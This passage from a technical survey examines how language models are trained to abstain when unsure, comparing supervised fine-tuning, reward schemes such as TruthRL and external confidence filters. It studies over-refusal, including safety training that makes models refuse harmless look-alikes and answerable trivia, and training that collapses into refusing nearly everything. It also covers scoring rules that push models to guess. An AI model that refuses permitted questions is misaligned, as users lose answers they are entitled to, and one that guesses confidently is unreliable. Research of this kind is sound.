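$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P')=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,M),$$

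where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An error counted as associated if this change was larger than the average change for right answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. It made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones.

The researchers then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They tested it on 200 new questions of each kind. It refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. So on familiar subjects, the training made the model no better at telling its errors from its right answers.

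Training on associated errors instead worked badly even on new questions of the same kind, of which the model refused only 33%. It refused 23.5% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors.

One explanation is that the model's internal activity reflects whether it recalls something about the subject more than whether its answer is true. The model recalls something about Obama, for example, both when it answers correctly and when it makes an associated error. A classifier using this activity ranked unassociated errors as more suspicious than right answers 93% of the time, but did so for associated errors only 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

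How much this matters depends on what users ask. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% of answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so associated errors made up almost three in ten of the errors. The line between the two types is somewhat arbitrary, since many right answers also fall below the average, but moving it probably wouldn't remove such a large gap in refusals.

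This may also explain why Yang and colleagues' training on trivia carried over well to questions about scientific papers from 2023. The model had never seen those papers, so its errors about them were probably unassociated.

Learned refusal can fail to carry over to a new subject. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), researchers trained small models to abstain on questions about when things happened or were true, then tested them on questions unrelated to time. They concluded that the ability was difficult to transfer to new domains.

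### Instructions as a sign

Refusal can depend on cues in the prompt. In the experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* described earlier, correct refusals fell to zero when the test prompts no longer told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

The result is surprising because half of the training prompts had no such instruction either. The model apparently learned to refuse only when the prompt included the instruction. The paper otherwise uses reinforcement learning and describes this experiment only as fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to SFT on replies that annotators wrote.

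In the main experiments, the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 refused about 30% of biography requests, and the 7-billion-parameter MiMo refused about 20%. The researchers describe this as caution learned on short questions and carried over to long replies. But the training also included questions that needed long replies and rewarded the models for making only supported claims in them, so the models may have learned to refuse biographies from those questions.

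Results on the *Minecraft* test also depend on the prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the original version of Trust-Align 3B the prompt template that the trained model used, its correct refusals rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, so the template alone accounts for about 40 of the 54 points that the training seemed to add.

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly refused | Answerable questions attempted |
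|---|---|---|
| Original, with the trained model's template | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| After refusal training | 89.3% | 43.6% |

The training itself raised correct refusals by about 14 points and cut attempts at answerable questions by 32 points. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would greatly overestimate how much the training helped.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also leaves open whether the model would still abstain without a warning that the task might not contain enough information. Both the training and test prompts include this warning, so a researcher would have to remove it from the test prompts to find out.

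### Six kinds of question without a definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline different kinds of unanswerable question. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and groups them into six kinds. The leopard and dog examples below are based on ones in the paper, and the others are invented.

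| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | Who is Japan's prime minister? (The office has changed hands since the model's training text ends.) |
| Subjective | Is jazz better than blues? |
| Underspecified context | The vet prescribed 5 mg per kg for my dog. How much should I give her? (The user doesn't give her weight.) |
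| Underspecified intent | What is the legal drinking age? (The user doesn't name a country.) |

An annotator can recognise all six kinds of question without testing the model, because none of them depends on whether a particular model has learned a recorded fact. We therefore couldn't infer from a good score how a model handles the question about Farrenc. A model can also pass the test without refusing, by asking for clarification, correcting the premise or giving a clear caveat.

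Models did much better on some kinds of questions than on others. Some were almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, while some almost never declined to answer a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score.

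Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through the stages of Tülu 3, a public training recipe that starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. SFT and then training on preferred and rejected replies made the model better at declining most kinds of questions, but worse at declining questions with missing context. Most of this drop came during SFT.

The researchers suggest that the training data contained few questions of this kind. That seems plausible, because people who write questions for annotators to answer usually include the necessary details. A model trained on thousands of complete questions may learn to treat every question as complete.

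Some of the improvement on other kinds of questions may come from training on similar questions. Tülu 3's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, and AbstentionBench includes CoCoNot's test questions. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears.

Training models to reason before they answer made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they came from. The reasoning models declined these questions 24% less often on average, even in maths and science. Some tests used maths problems with everything before the final question deleted. The models often made up the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

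Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at declining unanswerable ones, and on one set it got worse at declining. The models' written reasoning often mentioned doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem has a solution but don't say so in their answers. If so, examples whose final answers state the doubt would help these models more than training to recognize unanswerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this failure comes from training rewards for definite answers.

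Instructions helped here too. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models decline more often, without causing many more mistaken refusals.

The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* later used a shorter version of the benchmark to measure how training on its rewritten replies changed refusals. That version has 1,800 prompts covering unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions and missing context. Some recent models handle unanswerable questions well in other settings, as Gemma 4 31B did when Thakur and colleagues gave it search results.

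### When a model also learns safety refusals

Most assistants also learn to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals partly share an internal mechanism with refusals for lack of knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two kinds using 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, the model should refuse two requests and answer two close variants. For example, one of the requests to refuse might ask for an invented person's phone number, and the other for a real private person's number.

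The researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity on the answerable requests from its average on the refused ones:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{refuse}}-\bar{x}_{\text{answer}}.$$

Doing this separately for each kind of refusal produced directions with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 means identical). Adding either direction to a model's activity generally made it refuse more of the requests it should answer.

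A classifier trained to recognise the safety refusals also sorted the knowledge refusals correctly 81–86% of the time. One trained on the knowledge refusals sorted the safety refusals correctly only 58–63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They found that the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm share a component. Changing a model's activity along one direction also changed how often it refused the other kinds of questions.

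Both studies mainly use invented people, books and other things to represent missing knowledge, so their results are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar names than of how they handle half-remembered facts, such as dates.

The overlap affects behaviour. The *Unified Mechanistic Analysis* trained three chat models on knowledge refusals, safety refusals or both. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. The "harmless look-alikes" are safe requests that resemble dangerous ones.

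| Refusal training | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 20 | 17 | 21 | 26 | 63 |
| Knowledge only | 52 | 9 | 40 | 31 | 60 | 66 |
| Safety only | 49 | 19 | 32 | 65 | 12 | 57 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57 | 12 | 30 | 69 | 15 | 62 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42 | 8 | 50 | 95 | 75 | 47 |
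| Both mixed together | 38 | 14 | 48 | 71 | 16 | 55 |

Safety training alone made the model refuse 15 more trivia questions per 100. Almost all of these refusals replaced right answers, and the number of wrong answers barely changed. In Gemma 2 9B, the same training removed 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions. Qwen2.5 7B did better, losing 6 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse factual questions without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

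Knowledge refusals also spread to other kinds of questions. Training on them alone raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless look-alikes from 26% to 60% and Qwen's from 35% to 55%. Gemma's rate, which was already high, fell from 83% to 69%. From the classifier results, we would have expected much less spread in this direction.

Teaching knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second worked best. In Qwen and Gemma, this order cut wrong trivia answers by more than half and reduced right answers by less than one per 100 questions. The study attributes the opposite order's poor results to safety training, which may broadly suppress answers before the model learns to refuse selectively.

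Another explanation is that the last training stage matters most. The safety data also teaches models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama models trained on this data last refused few such requests, while the one trained on knowledge refusals last refused three-quarters of them. If so, a final round of training on answers to such requests might repair the damage whichever order the earlier stages came in, but the study didn't test that.

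The 21% figure for harmful requests is also hard to explain, because the untrained Llama refused every unsafe prompt in another test. The trivia results don't depend on that figure.

### Which questions to include

Most refusals in a dataset should be for ordinary questions that the model has failed in testing, because unanswerable questions can teach it to look for odd names and impossible dates. They should cover famous subjects as well as obscure ones, although the results for associated errors suggest that refusals about famous subjects will be hard to teach. Including both could also have a drawback, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that mixing the two kinds of error made its classifiers less reliable than they had been on unassociated errors alone.

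Unanswerable questions still belong in the training data, since users ask them and annotators can label them easily. An annotator should pair each one with a similar question that has an answer. Itai and colleagues used pairs that differed only in the relevant detail, such as the title of a real or an invented novel, to find a direction in the model's activity that changed refusals. It worked much better than a direction found with questions from unrelated datasets, probably because unrelated questions also differ in topic and style. Their experiment changed the model's activity rather than its training data, but the same explanation likely applies to both. Jain and colleagues' paired news questions worked in training for a similar reason.

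Each kind of missing information probably needs its own pairs of complete and incomplete questions. Tülu's training improved most kinds of refusal but made the model more willing to guess a dog's weight. An annotator can create a pair by deleting one necessary detail from a complete question. The target response to the incomplete version should ask for that detail, which is more useful than just saying "I don't know".

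Many of the training prompts should not tell the model that it may refuse, and the test prompts should not either. If the model will also learn safety refusals, the training data should include harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful replies. Current evidence suggests that it is safest to put these examples near the end of training.

Nobody has tested this whole mixture against a simpler one. A developer could start by leaving one kind of question out of the training data, such as questions about songs or questions with a missing detail, then measure how often the model refuses that kind. If the model refuses only the kinds it was trained to refuse, it needs a wider range of examples, and adding more of the same kinds is unlikely to help.

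## Can later training or an outside filter make the choice instead?

Most of the remedies so far build the choice between an answer and "I don't know" into the example replies, so someone has to match those replies to what a particular model knows. In the 2023 talk with the *Solo* example, Schulman proposed splitting the task between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, he wanted the fine-tuning data to include examples that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. Imitating them teaches a model how to do these things, but not when. It would learn when to do them through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and receives a score for each.

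### Scoring the model's own replies

In SFT, the year an annotator looks up for Farrenc's death becomes the target response. In reinforcement learning, the annotator uses the year only to grade what the model writes. A model that knows the year scores well, while one guessing among 50 equally likely years scores badly 49 times in 50. The scores therefore depend on what the model knows, even though the annotator still can't see it. Goldberg accepts that a few lucky guesses may encourage the model to make things up at first, but expects the bad scores to outweigh them in the long run.

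Reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know" and then moving on to reinforcement learning, though he worries that the model may overuse the phrase. A possible solution is to give right answers a very high score, refusals a medium-low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one, but he warns that this is hard to get right.

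OpenAI's method at the time made it harder to train a model to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". Its reward model, the software that scored replies during training, had learned from people's rankings to predict which of two answers was better, but it gave no useful signal of how much better. Schulman added that the people ranking the answers sometimes lacked the information to check them.

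### When does answering pay?

The earlier scoring rule gave a refusal 0 points, but the same reasoning works for any scores. Suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a refusal $b$ and a wrong answer $c$, with $a$ greater than $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $pa+(1-p)c$ on average by answering. This is more than $b$ when

$$p>\frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

| Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
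|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

With the scores in the top row, a guess at Farrenc's year that has a one-in-fifty chance of being right scores 0.02 points on average and a refusal scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer is scored −1, the same guess averages −0.96 points.

Only the relative distances between the scores matter. Scoring a correct answer 1, a refusal 0.5 and an error 0 gives the same 50% confidence threshold for answering as scoring them 1, 0 and −1, so partial credit for refusals works just like a penalty for errors.

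The rule also explains the results of Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment. Their model guessed when the scores set the threshold at 0%, and refused unfamiliar questions when the scores set it at 60%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models use the scores in the top row. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may give less than it would for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Developers who want to do well on these tests have a reason to let their models keep guessing.

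Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 1 point at a 50% threshold and 9 points at 90%. (For 75% the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

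The paper also explains why base models guess. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This applies to models whose probabilities match those of the text, and later training can make the two differ. Vempala says in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

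The threshold rule describes what a perfect score-maximiser would do. It is harder to show that benchmarks cause real models to guess, because a developer can score a model one way in training and another way in testing. The evidence is more direct when the training itself gives refusals a score of zero.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. All four models refused less after training. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. Oh and colleagues' model similarly stopped refusing when its training contained no unanswerable questions.

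To reverse this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini edit maths problems to make them unsolvable. In one example, someone erases one of a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start at 1, but the edited one doesn't. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on edited problems worked out that many sets fit the description and replied "I don't know."

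The table shows the effect of replacing 10% of the training problems with edited ones, on which the model earned 1 point for refusing and 0 for answering.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths right | Competition maths right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
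| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model did not refuse most unanswerable questions until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B's average maths accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

The factual questions, such as "Where are all aliens located?", aren't about maths, so refusals did carry over to another subject. But the researchers didn't report how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test. Every training question also came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate, which may have become a cue to refuse.

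The scoring wouldn't teach a model to admit it doesn't know a fact, either. Suppose the model assigns probability $u$ to a question having no answer, and would be right with probability $p$ if there is one. Refusing scores $u$ on average, and answering scores $(1-u)p$. For the question about Farrenc, $u$ is close to zero, so guessing scores higher even if the model has only a tiny chance of being right.

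### A separate score for refusals

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, whatever the reason for the refusal. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies to each question. It turns each reply's score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

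Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. A refusal scores 0, so its advantage is positive when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and negative when it contains more right ones. Because the group's answers show what the current model knows, developers don't need to label questions as known or unknown beforehand.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct performed on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it answered from memory. Figures are percentages of the questions.

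| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT, correct answers to all questions | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| SFT, refusals for questions the model failed 256 times | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right and −1 for anything else | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

TruthRL removed almost two-thirds of the wrong answers and very few right ones. When the model also received retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals did much worse. TruthRL also did worse when its scoring included the same labels, which were assigned before training. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels becoming outdated as the model learns.

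The habit also carried over to other datasets. On Natural Questions, where the model again answered from memory, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% and right answers barely changed. On school maths problems, a version trained with documents refused only 2.7% of the problems and got slightly more right than before training, while the model that learned refusals through SFT refused 91.3%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for a refusal, this time with retrieved documents:

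| Score for a refusal | Threshold by the rule | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. The researchers conclude that 0 is the best score for a refusal, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which already sets the threshold at 50%. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the model trained with a refusal score of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, at about 3 points per 100 questions against −2.

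### Starting with written refusals

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) followed the order Goldberg suggested. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 examples. For the unanswerable questions, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote replies that say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On these, a refusal earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if it correctly explained why the problem was unanswerable. On answerable problems, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

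| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Written examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| More written examples, covering the maths problems | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Written examples, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
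| The same, with no penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Written examples mattered more for the explanations than for the refusals. The original model already refused 9% of unanswerable questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised that to 65%. But the original model almost never produced a correct explanation, so there was little to reward, and the rate of correct explanations reached only 8.5%. This fits Goldberg's point about replies that a model never produces.

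Teaching refusal lowered accuracy on answerable questions. The model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true when Abstain-R1 is compared with the original model.

The −1 penalty for refusing an answerable question also makes refusal worse than a wrong answer. That suits a maths problem with enough information to solve it, but for the question about Farrenc it would favour a guess over an honest refusal.

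### When training collapses into refusal

The threshold rule assumes that training finds the best policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training may instead produce a model that refuses everything.

Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and let $v$ be an internal score that determines it, with $P=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training moves $v$ at a rate of

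$$P(1-P)\bigl[m-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr].$$

Here $m$ is the average gain from answering instead of refusing. The term with $\beta$ comes from the standard KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point $v_0$. Both are multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model almost always refuses, neither the reward nor the penalty therefore changes it much.

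This matters mainly because questions share most of a model's parameters, so learning to refuse hard questions can also lower $v$ for easy ones. If answering everything loses points on average, the model may drift toward refusing everything. Its average score then rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 held-out easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1. Training on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability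 of answering also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000.

The researchers deliberately chose mixtures on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to start with either an answer marker or a refusal marker, and the researchers did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data may have been easier. But before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got 31% of the CRAG questions right from memory and 48% wrong, so answering everything would already have lost points overall. After TruthRL, it still answered a third of the questions, and about three-quarters of those answers were right. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, easier data can't be the whole explanation.

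### Answer rates that are hard to adjust

Another problem with GRPO is that dividing by the standard deviation can remove the effect of a penalty's size. Suppose that seven of eight replies are refusals and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9 points. Che and colleagues show that, as a result, training acts as if the penalty were always 1 when a model rarely answers a question. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 points to get a threshold of 82% gets 50% in these cases.

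Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that TruthRL's coverage was hard to control. They trained three models on each of three sets of factual questions, scoring refusals at −0.5, 0 or 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, changing the refusal score changed coverage by less than 5 points. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, coverage at the three scores was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

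They also tried lower scores for refusing with that model. At −1, the same score as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the score further changed little. By the threshold rule, a score of −0.9 should make the model refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores would explain this jump. In a group of four wrong answers scored −1 and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is 2 whether it scores −0.9 or 0. The advantage disappears only if the refusal also scores exactly −1. Zhang and colleagues instead cite Che and colleagues' account of vanishing gradients, but under that account the models should drift toward refusing everything, and they still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions. Coverage is also not always stuck. Wei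 and colleagues' refusal rate ranged from 15% to 34% with the same three scores, though they gave the model retrieved documents, so the result may depend on the setting.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to adjust training to the difficulty of each question. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of attempted answers that are right within a group of replies. TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every refusal in the group. If one attempt is right and four are wrong, $\hat p$ is 0.2 and each refusal gains 0.6. If four are right and one is wrong, each refusal loses 0.6.

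The researchers add this after GRPO has computed the advantages. Changing the refusal's score directly also shifted the group average, which weakened the signal for rare correct answers on hard questions. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

TIAR scored higher than TruthRL's fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets of unanswerable questions, by a measure that combines missed and mistaken refusals. This result comes from a single training run of 20 steps. TIAR's adjustment also changes sign at $\hat p=0.5$, where TruthRL's scoring already switches from favouring refusals to favouring answers. It therefore strengthens the existing incentives on each side of that threshold but doesn't let a developer choose a different one, such as 75%.

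Che and colleagues propose taking refusal out of the training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reply earns

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-q)^2.$$

The last part is highest on average when $q$ equals the true chance of being right. On its own, it would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79 points, while one that always answers wrongly and reports 0 earns 1 point. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive. After training, the developer picks a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it.

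In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The software read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### Filtering answers from outside

An outside filter needs no training for confidence or refusal. The model answers every question, a separate method estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the software withholds answers that score below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared this with trained refusal. Each trained model answers a fixed share of the questions, so they adjusted the filter to answer the same number and compared the risk.

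At equal coverage, a method can lower risk by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and both methods answer 70 questions:

| | Outside filter | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Originally wrong answers withheld | 24 | 24 |
| Originally right answers withheld | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers corrected, minus right answers spoiled | 0 | 5 |
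| Wrong answers left | 16 | 11 |
| Risk | 23% | 16% |

Both methods choose equally well, and the trained model wins only because it answers better. Zhang and colleagues write this as

$$r=\frac{r_0}{k}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-k}{k}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$r_0$ is the original risk and $k$ is the coverage. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, here 5/70. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, here 24/30.

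They applied this to TruthRL and to three filters on the untrained models, averaging over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Withheld questions that were originally wrong | Gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: probability of the answer's words | 59.5% | 0 |
| Filter: the model's rating of whether its answer is true | 74.8% | 0 |
| Filter: agreement in meaning among ten more replies | 84.6% | 0 |
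| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL chose better than the weaker filters but no better than the strongest one. Its remaining advantage came from better answers.

That suggests giving the filter a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only for accuracy, scoring a right answer 1 and anything else −1, and then added a filter. Their best filter was a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. They call the combination TAPS and compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for refusals. The table shows average risk at equal coverage, with TruthRL averaged over its three refusal scores.

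| Trained refusal method | Risk of that method | Untrained model with probe | TAPS with probe | TAPS advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 1.5 points |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 8.1 points |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 9.4 points |

A filter on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Only TruthRL and TAPS did better than the filter, with TAPS slightly ahead of TruthRL.

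TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its lead depends on one model. For Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, TAPS's risk was 5 points lower on average. For the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. These results suggest that a filter can match the best method for training a model to refuse, and sometimes beat it.

The set-up may also partly explain the gap to R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested the version that keeps the correct answers to unknown questions, and trained it for four epochs instead of the one used in the original study. The longer training may have done more damage.

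Accuracy training improved the answers in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often weakened the model's own signs of confidence, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who updates a model should therefore refit its filter too.

The decomposition is exact as arithmetic, but it doesn't fully separate the ability to answer from the ability to choose whether to answer, because it scores every refusal by what the *original* model knew. Suppose the original model gets Farrenc's year wrong and training teaches it the right one. If the trained model refuses the question, the formula counts this over-refusal as a good refusal. If it answers correctly, the formula counts the success as better answering, although the model also had to recognise that it now knew the year.

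A developer can also combine later training with an outside filter. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL-trained Qwen3 8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but not at higher coverage. The filter can withhold more of such a model's answers, but it can't recover an answer the model has refused to give.

### What a filter cannot do

All these comparisons use short factual questions with one right answer, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so the results don't show how well a filter works on unfamiliar kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, retrieved documents and agents for future work. A long reply would also need a score for each claim.

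The model inside a filtered system doesn't learn to say "I don't know". TAPS even trains its model with the kind of scoring that eliminated refusals in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The user may see an honest refusal, but the filter produced it after the model had guessed. Anyone who runs the same model without the filter gets the guesses.

An outside filter can also come too late when a model acts on its own answers. An assistant that books a train might guess the departure time and buy a ticket before it writes a reply for the filter to check. A model that can recognise its own uncertainty could look up the time first. It could also tell the user which detail it lacks, as Abstain-R1 learned to do, whereas a filter based on a single confidence score can only withhold the answer.

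However, a filter lets a developer set a different threshold for each use without retraining the model, as long as the filter's estimates are accurate for that use.
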